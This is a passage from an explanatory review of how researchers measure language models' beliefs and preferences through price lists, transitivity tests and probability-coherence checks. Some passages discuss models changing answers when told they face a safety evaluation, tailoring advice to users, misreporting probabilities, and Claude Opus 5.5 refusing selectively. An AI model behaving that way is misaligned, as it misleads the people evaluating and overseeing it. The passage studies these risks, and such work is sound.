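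The trimming of the scores matters more for detecting misreporting. For the reworded prompts, Mikaelson and colleagues measured the gap only across the 80% of certainty equivalents that varied least, which keeps one odd prompt from dominating the score. But one of the semantic variants told the model that the question was part of an AI safety evaluation. A model that changed its answers only when told this could still score zero, because the trimming would remove the one result that showed the change.

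The trend across generations is clearer. Mikaelson and colleagues gave the gamble to 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. The certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, and their answers became more stable. The smaller models changed less regularly. The "mini" size went from 7.23 to 10.02 in one generation, and the "nano" size fell from 8.97 to 7.06 before rising again. By GPT-5.6, all sizes were within half a token of what Mikaelson and colleagues call perfect risk neutrality.

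A perfectly risk-neutral model has a measured switch point of about 9.5 tokens, although the gamble is worth 10 on average, because the rows are one token apart. The model gambles when the sure amount is 9. If it takes the sure amount at 10, where the two options are equally good, its fitted curve crosses 50% halfway between the two rows. The list can't distinguish this model from a slightly risk-averse one that would switch at 9.3.

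The models' answers were not this stable on every gamble. In a second test, Mikaelson and colleagues offered a coin toss that paid either half or one and a half times an average amount, and they raised that average from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% of the average payment to avoid the gamble at $10 million. That share rose from about 5% to about 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

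A model's valuation can also depend on who benefits. Kimi K3 valued the 20-token gamble at 9.60 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.76 when choosing for a human. Dividing by 20 would give implied beliefs of 48% and 39% about the same coin toss. GPT-5.6 Sol valued the gamble at 9.50 in both cases. Anyone using a certainty-equivalent list to measure a model's beliefs would therefore need to correct for risk attitude at the same stakes and with the same beneficiary, or use matching probabilities instead.

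Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to answer, a problem that rarely comes up with people. When it was choosing tokens for itself, it refused every time. In a scenario about how many decisions an AI system could make without human review, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. Mikaelson and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis. If a model refuses more often when it leans towards one option, a choice curve drawn from its remaining answers could be badly misleading.

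### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

Researchers can also elicit a certainty equivalent by asking for a price. In a preregistered experiment of 25,920 calls, a researcher asked four models (Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5) to choose between two gambles and, in separate conversations, to name a selling price for each. One gamble in each pair had a high chance of a small prize, and the other had a low chance of a large one. A 90% chance of $10 and a 30% chance of $30 would be such a pair. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in the 1970s that people often choose the gamble with the likelier prize but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize.

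Let a be the share of choices that go to the likelier prize, and b the share of price comparisons in which it gets the higher price, counting ties as half. If the researcher pairs choices and prices at random, they disagree at a rate of

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b

If a model chooses the likelier prize 80% of the time but prices it higher 35% of the time, the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59%. In the main version of the experiment, the rate averaged 48.4% at the models' lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at their highest.

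These rates alone don't show a conflict, because a model that was indifferent between the gambles, and picked and priced them at random, would score 50%. But if choices and prices favoured the likelier prize equally often, the two kinds of disagreement would be equally common, and one was much more common than the other. At the lowest settings, 38.9 of the 48.4 percentage points came from models choosing the likelier prize but pricing the larger one higher, and 9.5 came from the opposite. At the highest settings, the split was 25.4 to 5.3.

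The researcher also calculated the minimum disagreement possible under any pairing of the answers, which for each pair of gambles is the difference between a and b. This minimum averaged 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest. Chance inflates this figure because each share came from only ten samples, but even a completely undecided model would average a difference of roughly 16 points, well short of 34. The models also made few errors when one gamble was plainly better, so they could evidently compare gambles.

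The author therefore seems right that the pattern is not just noise, although some of the gap could arise if pricing is noisier than choosing. One explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while pricing draws attention to the size of the prize because the answer is in dollars. If so, the inconsistency is systematic but serves no goal, so it counts as confusion. Experimenters could also infer different beliefs from the same model depending on whether they ask it for a price or offer it a series of choices.

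### Improving one thing at a time

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested models on outcomes that are harder to compare than tokens and dollars because they have no common unit. An earlier experiment by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found that models' forced choices between such outcomes fitted stable values, and did so more closely in larger models. Ajayi and colleagues took 100 options from that experiment and varied one property of each to make a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best. One ladder starts with a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes and ends with the same person feeling happier than ever before.

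According to the presentation of *Incoherent Values?*, models correctly ranked two versions from the same ladder 97.3% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues then had the models compare every version with a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator from death. As in a price list, the chance of choosing the ladder option should never fall as that option gets better. On average, the models' rankings met this standard only 59.5% of the time. For instance, GLM-4.5 Hybrid became less likely to prefer human happiness to saving the alligator at two of the six steps up the ladder.

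Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at about 80%. A version of GLM-4.5 that hadn't been trained to act as an assistant scored 10.1%, while the trained version scored more than 70%. Models generally scored higher when they were allowed to reason. Size alone explained little, since the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% or 41.3%, depending on the settings.

Some of these failures are probably due to chance. In the alligator example, the model made each comparison 20 times. If its true chance of picking the ladder option rises from 50% to 55% between one version and the next, 20 trials of each will show a fall almost a third of the time. Mikaelson and colleagues ignore dips of that size, but a strict test counts them as failures. Even so, many models switch cleanly in the token gamble, where both options are numbers, and far fewer do when comparing happiness with an alligator.

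### Lottery scores and advice

A preference measured by a price list should also show up elsewhere. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested this with 54 models and 547 people. They measured attitudes to risk with price lists and with surveys, which ask questions such as how likely the respondent would be to take a skydiving class. They then compared the scores with the advice the models gave on real dilemmas, such as that of a person who wants to pay for training in a new career but fears wasting time and money. Another model judged which of two replies gave the riskier advice.

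Fish and colleagues kept 29 of the 54 models for the main analysis, because the others were too inconsistent or made too many mistakes. Among the 29, survey scores predicted how risky a model's advice was, but lottery scores did not, even though Fish and colleagues wrote a second set of lists for models, with prizes of up to a billion dollars. Survey scores also predicted whether a model preferred riskier advice when rating others' replies, as they did for people. Five newer models that passed the same checks roughly fitted the pattern. The evidence is limited because the 29 models come from a handful of companies and so are not independent cases.

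Claude Opus 5, for example, gave itself a 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 for going whitewater rafting at high water, but it chose a certain $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million. The gamble is worth $100,000 on average. The model wrote that someone facing such a decision only once would almost certainly regret gambling. Fish and colleagues suggest that in this case the survey measures openness to experience, while the lottery measures caution about money. If so, both answers could be sincere.

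They also tested whether models tailor their advice to what the user wants to hear, which would be a simple form of strategic misreporting. Using 44,196 pieces of advice, they checked whether models recommended the riskier option more often to people who were more willing to take risks. The estimated effect was 0.032, compared with 0.051 for the model's own survey score. The 0.032 estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but modest tailoring is still possible.

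### A preference or a calculation

Fish and colleagues found that the price lists they used with people barely separated the models. Each list offered a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of $10 against sure amounts from nothing to $10. The most common score was −0.017, which a model gets if it calculates the lottery's average payment and chooses the sure amount only when it is at least as large. At 25% and 75%, such a model switches to the sure amount as it passes the average of $2.50 or $7.50, and scores zero. At 50%, it takes the sure $5 when the options tie, so its certainty equivalent is recorded as $4.50, which is too low by 0.05 of the prize. The average over the three lists is −0.017. Fish and colleagues concluded that models often treat small lotteries as maths problems, and that stakes of at least $1,000 are needed to tell models apart.

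Mikaelson and colleagues offer the same explanation for the trend they found. A model that calculates 0.5 × 20 = 10 and compares the result with the sure amount will switch sharply between the gamble and the sure amount at 10, however the prompt is worded. Older models were closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the rows together and when the prompt told them to reason first, both of which make the calculation easier. In *More Than Just Style* (2026), stating a gamble's calculated average, without changing its chances or prizes, altered many choices by small models that had taken on a personality. Llama 3.1 8B changed 82.5% of its choices under one personality and 50.0% under its opposite.

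Better arithmetic is only part of the explanation. Mikaelson and colleagues had other models classify the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices of the option with the lower average. Most models, old and new, had stated an average in at least 93% of these cases, and it was rarely wrong. The older models tended to give the scenario more weight than the average. Newer ones more often ignored the scenario. Among the choices that followed the average, the share whose reasoning never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. However, the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the choices.

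Other rules can also produce a clean switch. Models were cautious in scenarios where a bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank. Rewording these scenarios moved the switching points by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the range, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 in three scenarios where the low outcome was just a smaller number. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that answers are stable when a model can settle on one rule, whatever that rule is.

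The rule of taking the higher average holds only over a limited range. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly stable with tokens but became cautious with millions of dollars, even though the prompt for the dollar gambles included the average. Both it and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse when choosing a fund for teachers' pensions, which their behaviour with 20 tokens would not have predicted. Someone who infers preferences from choices could call a model risk-neutral wherever it always takes the higher average, however it arrives at its choices, but could not assume that it is risk-neutral elsewhere.

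Scale has not always pushed models towards calculation either. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave classic psychology questions to models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier. In one question about preferences, a respondent who has received $1,000 chooses between a sure $500 more and a coin toss for another $1,000. In another version, the respondent has received $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a coin toss that could lose them $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same in both versions, but most people take the sure amount in the first and gamble in the second. More advanced models gave more human-like answers to preference questions. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one of the six, and Claude 3 Opus to four.

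The same study found the opposite trend on questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power helped them find correct statistical answers. The questions differ from those in the 2026 price lists, so the results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that the recent move towards risk neutrality comes from how developers now train models, not just from scale.

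The objection about calculation also applies to lists that measure beliefs. In a matching-probability list, the model has to supply its own probability of rain. If it picks a figure, honest or not, and compares it with the known chance in each row, it will switch once however the rows are arranged. When a model writes down a probability before choosing, using the list is close to asking it for that probability directly eleven times. Putting each row in a separate conversation makes the test somewhat harder, because the model has to arrive at the same figure every time. It could still arrive at the same false figure if it had the same reason to misreport in every conversation.

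## Transitivity tests and what a cycle means

A price list checks choices along a scale the experimenter has built, where each row is plainly better than the one before. A transitivity test works without such a scale by checking for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which no ranking of the three options can fit.

If the options are bets with the same prize, ranking them means ranking how likely each is to win. Suppose three bets each pay $100, one if it rains tomorrow in Oslo, one if it rains in Lima and one if it rains in Cairo. If a respondent with no other stake in the weather prefers the Oslo bet to the Lima bet, Lima to Cairo and Cairo to Oslo, the three probabilities would have to satisfy P(Oslo) > P(Lima) > P(Cairo) > P(Oslo), which is impossible.

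Avoiding cycles is only a small part of coherence. A respondent who would rather bet on "rain and wind in Oslo" than on "rain in Oslo" breaks the rules of probability, even if their ranking of bets contains no cycles.

Few published tests of language models use bets on events. Most ask about tasks, moral values, investments or states of the world, so a cycle shows inconsistency in what the model favours rather than in what it thinks is likely. The tests closest to measuring belief ask the model to compare facts, such as the populations of two cities. All of these tests use the same statistics, which can be misread in the same ways.

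### When the answers vary

A model may pick Oslo over Lima in 70 conversations out of 100, so the transitivity rule has to apply to probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that majorities not form a cycle: if P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 50%, then P(A over C) must be at least 50% too. Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least as large as the larger of the other two. If those two are 70% and 60%, a P(A over C) of 55% passes the weak test but fails the strong one, which requires 70%, and 40% fails both.

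The strong form follows if each option has a score and only the gap between two scores affects how often one beats the other. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) calls this linear stochastic transitivity. If A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so the choice between A and C should be the most lopsided. In the Bradley–Terry model, a common version, the odds multiply. If the odds are 7 to 3 that A beats B and 3 to 2 that B beats C, A should beat C at odds of 7 to 2, or 78% of the time.

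But a respondent can have a single ranking and still fail the strong test, if some options are harder to judge than others. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted a model that allows for this. Each option's value varies around an average μ with its own variance σ², and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let A, B and C average 1, 0 and −0.5, with variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. Then A beats B 84% of the time and B beats C 57% of the time, but A beats C only 69% of the time. This could describe a model that knows the climates of Oslo and Lima well and guesses afresh about Cairo in every conversation.

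Another possibility is that the respondent has several complete rankings and draws one at random for each answer. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested this mixture model, which for three options requires

0 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

If A always beats B and B always beats C, for example, every ranking in the mixture has A above C, so A must always beat C.

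The tests can give different results for the same probabilities. The last column of the table below shows the chance of a cycle when the model answers each pair once, in a separate conversation.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong | Mixture | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | pass | pass | pass | 25% |
| 70% | 60% | 78% | pass | pass | pass | 19% |
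| 84% | 57% | 69% | pass | fail | pass | 19% |
| 70% | 60% | 55% | pass | fail | pass | 26% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | fail | fail | pass | 28% |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | fail | fail | pass | 33% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | pass | fail | fail | 50% |

### How many cycles to expect by chance

There are two possible cycles among three options, one in each direction. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) measures the chance of getting either one from independent draws, which is

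P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) + P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C)

If every choice is a coin flip, each product is 1/8 and the total is 25%. Counting gives the same result, since two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles.

A respondent with coherent beliefs can have a cycle rate of 25%. Someone offered bets on three separate tosses of a fair coin has no reason to prefer any of them, and will cycle a quarter of the time if forced to choose. The respondent in the second row, who follows one ranking with ordinary noise, cycles 19% of the time. If A beat B and B beat C 95% of the time each, the rate under the Bradley–Terry model would be only 0.5%. The cycle rate can therefore fall because the choices have become firmer, even if the ranking behind them has not improved.

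Repeating each question many times and comparing majorities removes most of the noise, but a cycle in the majorities is still ambiguous because it can arise even when every answer comes from a transitive ranking. Suppose a respondent draws equally from the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. A is above B in the first and third, B is above C in the first two, and C is above A in the last two. Each of these preferences has a two-thirds majority, and together they form a cycle. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet described the same paradox in voting.

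When each question is asked in a separate conversation, this respondent produces a cycle a third of the time. If it kept one ranking throughout each conversation, asking all three questions in the same conversation would eliminate the cycles. With a model, that result would be ambiguous, because the model would see its earlier answers and might simply stay consistent with them.

Random choices are more likely to contain a cycle when there are more options. If a coin flip decides every pair among n options, the chance of no cycle is n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2), which is 75% for three options, 12% for five and 0.24% for seven. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) therefore scores transitivity separately for each group size. It also points out that when some pairs are missing, checking every set of three options can miss a cycle of four.

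### Position bias and forced choice

Many models favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of its content. In the extreme case, a model would always pick the first option. How this position bias affects the results of a transitivity test depends on the test's design.

If the experimenter always lists the three options in the same sequence, the model picks A over B, B over C and A over C, which is a perfect ranking. Reversing the sequence reverses the ranking. If the experimenter instead places the options at random and asks about each pair once, the model's choices form a cycle 25% of the time. If the experimenter asks in both orders and pools the answers, every pair comes out at 50% and the model passes all three tests, though it has not expressed a preference in any of these designs.

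In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured position bias by giving 12 models a choice between two identical investment portfolios. Their index is 1 when a model splits its choices evenly and 0 when it always picks the same position. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.000, and GPT-4o scored 0.009. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score, 0.836.

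To remove the bias, they presented each pair of different portfolios in both orders and took half the difference in log-odds. Suppose being first adds 3 to the log-odds of an option and being the preferred portfolio adds 1. The log-odds of picking the first option are then 4 (98%) when the preferred portfolio comes first and 2 (88%) when it comes second. Half the difference is 1, which corresponds to choosing the preferred portfolio 73% of the time. Averaging the preferred portfolio's share of choices across the two orders would give 55%. Both methods identify the same preferred portfolio, but they give different strengths of preference, which affects the result of the strong test.

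Researchers disagree about what position bias means. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always picking "A" is how a model expresses indifference when forced to choose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) counts the resulting cycles as incoherence, whatever their cause. That view makes sense for someone worried that a trader could exploit the model, but the first is more useful for measuring beliefs, because a model that thinks two events equally likely doesn't contradict itself by always betting on the one listed first. An experimenter could test whether a model is indifferent by raising the prize on the bet listed second from $100 to $101. An indifferent model should switch to that bet, while a model that ignores the content of the bets won't.

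Another approach is to let the model decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends". Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of answers were neutral. A forced choice would have turned these answers into apparent preferences.

Mahajan and colleagues compared the models' rankings of abstract values with rankings inferred from their choices in 3,000 dilemmas, but did not count cycles. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose a side in both parts, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers about the abstract values. When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many of them, because too few definite choices were left to build a ranking.

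The neutral answers were dropped before the values were ranked. Doing this in a transitivity test would remove the close comparisons, where cycles are most common, and so make a model look more consistent. "Equal" and "depends" also need separate treatment, because "equal" is a judgement about two likelihoods, while "depends" may mean that the model has formed no judgement or that the question left out information needed to answer it.

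### Whether cycles become rarer in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more coherent values. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They usually asked each question ten times and pooled the answers from both orders of the options. The chance of a cycle among three outcomes fell sharply as models got larger, to below 1% in the largest. Later researchers set out to test the finding that coherence increases with size.

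Larger models also chose more firmly, which by itself lowers the cycle rate. But a rate below 1% also requires the preferences to follow an order, because a model with a firm but arbitrary preference for each pair would still cycle about 25% of the time.

Wang and colleagues wanted choices with consequences, so they had 20 models pick one of two tasks and then do it. One experiment used 900 pairs of Quora-style questions per model. Another used 720 pairs of professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark. They randomized the positions of the two options and counted cycles in the raw choices.

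On the questions, more capable models cycled less, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. Some of this came from position bias. When two professional tasks were otherwise equally attractive, Llama 3.3 70B, one of the weakest models, had odds of 257 to 1 of picking the first. Models that reasoned before answering had much less position bias on average.

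When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the most position bias, the correlation on the questions weakened to −0.60. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, was −0.43 and no longer statistically significant with 14 models. On the professional tasks, the correlation among the 13 remaining models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. More capable models also had stronger preferences, so the trend may reflect an unknown mix of firmer choices, less position bias and better-ordered preferences.

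Buchanan and Foster corrected for position before testing transitivity. The models chose between portfolios, each with a stated average return and level of risk, and had to answer at once, without reasoning. The score was the share of chains that were consistent. For instance, a model that preferred A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Random choice would score 0.5, since the last comparison would be consistent with the earlier ones half the time.

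These scores are good, but the test is easy, because two numbers describe each portfolio completely and a model that always took the higher return would never cycle. The scores also reflect only which portfolio the model favours. The strength of its preferences was much less stable. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others often changed the odds between those two.

Song and colleagues earlier found few violations in ten Llama models choosing between gambles with stated odds. They ran 600 tests, half of weak transitivity and half of the mixture model, and found substantial evidence against transitivity in 11. Ten of the 11 were failures of the mixture model. Seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and six from a single format, which gave the chances as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize.

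All 11 failures came from models trained to chat or follow instructions. The base models, which had no such training, never failed, but they aren't necessarily more rational. Song and colleagues pooled the answers from the two orders in which each pair of options was shown, so a base model that chose by position alone would have scored 50% on every pair and passed.

### One ranking, several or none

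Two studies from late 2026 are much less favourable. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. Each model compared all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models. The researchers turned reasoning off and took the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from the models, so there was no sampling noise.

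Of the 60 sets, 36 passed the weak test. Only 13 fitted the mixture model, and eight passed a stricter version of the weak test, in which the AI had to follow one ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair. Six of those eight came from GPT-5.2. Reversing the presentation order changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok 4.1 moved physical care from the worst violation to the second least bad.

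The 36 passes are more impressive than they look, because choosing by coin flip would rank seven options without a cycle only about once in 400 attempts. The order effects may be somewhat weaker than 26 out of 30 suggests, because a ranking of seven counts as changed even if only two neighbours swap places. A set fails if just one of its 35 possible triples forms a cycle, so a model could fail every set in this study and still have a cycle rate of 3%.

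When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test, with nearly the same ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash fitted the mixture model after averaging, although none of its 12 sets did separately. Llama 4 was the exception, with 11 of the 35 triples still cycling, compared with about nine expected from coin flips.

Averaging over presentation orders can produce a ranking that appears in neither order. Suppose that in one order a model chooses A over B 95% of the time, B over C 95% and A over C 20%. In the other order the figures are 30%, 30% and 95%. Each set contains a cycle and fails the mixture test. The averages are 62.5%, 62.5% and 57.5%, which contain no cycle, pass the mixture test and rank A above B above C. But averaging over the two orders is also the standard way to remove position bias. Wasson and colleagues averaged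 over orders and severity levels together, so we can't tell from their result whether averaging made a useful correction or produced an artefact.

This matters for the earlier claim because Mazeika and colleagues pooled the two orders before counting cycles. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested each order and wording separately as well as together. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from four lists of 50 items. Depending on the list, the models had to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the US city with more people or the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life.

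Chawla and colleagues used the strong test. They ordered the items by how often each won, and for every three items measured how far P(A over C) fell below the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C). If those two are 70% and 60%, and P(A over C) is 55%, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from a respondent with one ranking and ordinary noise, and compared the average shortfalls with the models'. In nearly all cases, the models' shortfalls were too large for ordinary noise to explain, and they remained too large when the order and wording were fixed.

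The excess varied widely. With order and wording fixed, it was typically 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities and 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car. With so many repeated answers, a test can reject the hypothesis of a perfect ranking because of deviations too small to matter in practice.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking could produce these answers, whatever the noise. But their test assumes that the noise is the same for every item. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows it to differ, and the respondent with probabilities of 84%, 57% and 69% has a shortfall of 15 points despite having one ranking. Differing noise cannot explain majority cycles. GPT-OSS 20B gave one when it chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The average shortfall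 doesn't show how common such cycles are.

The difference between the weak and strong tests therefore accounts for much of the conflict. Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Buchanan and Foster looked for cycles and found few or a declining number, whereas Chawla and colleagues looked for departures from a precise pattern of preference strengths and found them almost everywhere. Both findings can be true of a model that has a consistent preference ranking but applies it unevenly. The choice of test explains less of the gap with Wasson and colleagues, whose models often failed even the weak test. Those failures are more likely due to the all-or-nothing scoring, the separate treatment of the two orders, and questions on which the models had no settled view.

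The two late studies also report different results on mixtures, but they used different tests. Chawla and colleagues fitted up to five rankings, plus some random guessing, to each model's pooled answers. In most cases this predicted held-out answers at least as well as a single ranking. Wasson and colleagues found that mixtures seldom fitted, but they required a mixture to satisfy every inequality exactly, which is much harder than predicting better than one ranking. When they pooled answers, they also found that mixtures fitted well.

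Several rankings also don't explain everything Chawla and colleagues observed. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough on isotopes, cities and the runaway car, yet the model failed the strong test on all three. Uneven noise is a natural explanation for the rest.

Their two factual lists are the closest any of these studies comes to testing beliefs. DeepSeek-R1 14B had about three rankings of the 50 cities. In two of them, which together accounted for 41% of its answers, Denver was the third-largest city and nearly level with New York. In the most common ranking Denver was 41st, while its true rank is 19th. Triples that included Denver failed the strong test 13.8% of the time, compared with an average of 5.7%.

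A cycle could be deliberate, but the model had nothing obvious to gain by misplacing Denver, so this looks like confusion. The confusion is specific to Denver rather than noise spread evenly over every answer. Someone who asked only once could get a definite answer based on either view of Denver, with no sign of the other.

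## Tests of whether one belief could explain all the answers

Price lists and transitivity tests each check one consequence of having a coherent belief, so a model can pass both and still break the rules of probability. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes checking every consequence at once, using theorems from decision theory about when a set of answers could have come from a single belief, a single set of preferences, or both.

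Each of these theorems gives a condition that a set of answers meets if and only if at least one coherent belief fits them all. If the answers break the condition, no such belief exists. If they meet it, no further test of the same answers could rule out every coherent belief, though new answers might. Because the tests don't require knowing the correct answers, a computer can generate the questions in large numbers.

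### De Finetti's theorem and the largest sure loss

By de Finetti's theorem, a set of reported probabilities fits some probability distribution if and only if no combination of bets at those odds guarantees the respondent a loss. The test treats each report p_i as a price at which the respondent will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if event i happens. A bettor chooses a stake b_i on each event, positive to buy tickets from the respondent and negative to sell them. The largest loss the bettor can guarantee is

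L = max over b of [ min over ω of Σ_i b_i (1_i(ω) − p_i) ], with Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1

where ω runs over the possible states of the world, and 1_i(ω) is 1 if event i happens in that state and 0 if not. The limit on total stakes makes L a loss per dollar staked. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly, and L is zero exactly when the reports are coherent.

Suppose a respondent reports 0.6 for A and 0.5 for not-A. The bettor sells the respondent half a ticket on each, for 30 + 25 = 55 cents. One of the two events must happen, and the winning half-ticket pays 50 cents. The respondent loses 5 cents either way, so L = 0.05.

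L also measures how far the reports are from the nearest coherent belief. It equals the smallest d such that moving each report by at most d makes them all fit one belief. Here, moving both by 0.05 gives 0.55 and 0.45. This distance is useful for noisy respondents, whose reports almost never fit perfectly.

The program can also find conflicts that comparing reports two at a time would miss. A respondent might give a probability of 0.4 to each of three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Any two of these reports are compatible because they leave 0.2 for the third outcome, but all three add up to 1.2, so L is 0.2/3, or about 0.067.

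Suppose a respondent believes A is 80% likely but reports 0.3 for A and 0.7 for not-A. The reports add up to one, so L = 0 and the respondent passes. Given its real belief, it would expect to lose 50 cents on average by selling a ticket on A for 30 cents. But that loss isn't guaranteed, and calculating it requires the 80% that the respondent did not report. An honest respondent can also fail, because a decision maker can "truthfully" hold beliefs that break the rules of probability, as Yamin and colleagues point out.

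The theorem assumes that respondents would take either side of a bet at the price they state, but people who dislike unknown odds may not. Such a person might pay at most 50 cents for a ticket on rain and 30 cents for one on a dry day. Treating those prices as probabilities gives an L of 0.1, but the person would refuse to sell at them, so nobody could make a guaranteed profit from the person.

### How well models' probabilities fit together

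In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers a question with a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In one set, the labels were that one sentence entails another, that it contradicts it, or that it does neither. The researchers asked separately whether a label applied, whether it did not apply, whether one of the other two applied, and which of the three applied.

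The probabilities of "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to one. Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average, equivalent to a guaranteed loss of about 3 cents per dollar staked. Its answers also varied slightly when Li and colleagues repeated a question, but that variation would explain an error of only about 0.013.

Part of Qwen's incoherence comes from the method used to measure its probabilities. When the measure was the probability that the network assigned to "yes" as its next word, the average miss was 0.293, and the probabilities for a statement and its negation usually added up to less than one. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model in effect answered "no" to both. When Qwen instead wrote down a probability, the average miss was 0.122, and the two probabilities added up to slightly more than one on average.

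Jev's errors depended on the form of the question. Exactly one of three labels applies to each item, so its probabilities for the three should add up to 1. They added up to 1.14 on average (0.38 per label instead of one third), and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Psychologists have described the same excess in people. Nothing in the task seems to reward it, so it looks like confusion, though very regular confusion. Jev was also much less coherent where it was unsure. Its average miss on negations was 0.142 when its probability for the label was between 30% and 70%, and 0.018 when that probability was at least 90% or at most 10%. Li and colleagues used only one wording of each question, so some of these errors may come from the wording of the questions rather than their logic.

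They also cite an audit that calculated de Finetti's sure loss on 4,749 families of related questions. Jev scored 0.081, and open-weight language models without special tuning scored between 0.141 and 0.205. In another comparison they cite, GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1.

Coherence also restricts how a probability should change with evidence. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of kidney disease, and estimates that a test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 30% of people without it. By Bayes' rule, a positive result should raise the chance to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%. If the model then reports 60%, its answers are inconsistent, whether or not the patient has the disease.

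Reasoning before answering makes a large difference to such calculations. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models identify made-up proteins from laboratory results, with all the necessary probabilities supplied in the prompt. In one case, Gemma 4 31B gave the most likely protein a probability of 64% without reasoning and the correct 97% with reasoning.

Applying Bayes' rule to a model's own probabilities doesn't always improve its answers. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation, which suggests that the models' stated beliefs about the world were wrong to begin with. An answer that conflicts with a model's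 other answers may therefore be the best informed of them. In the kidney example, 60% could be closer to the truth than 43% if the model had misstated how accurate the test is.

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions*, a 2025 paper, found that updating on extra information also often made models' probabilities less accurate. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that, among models without chat training, larger and more capable ones followed Bayes' rule more closely.

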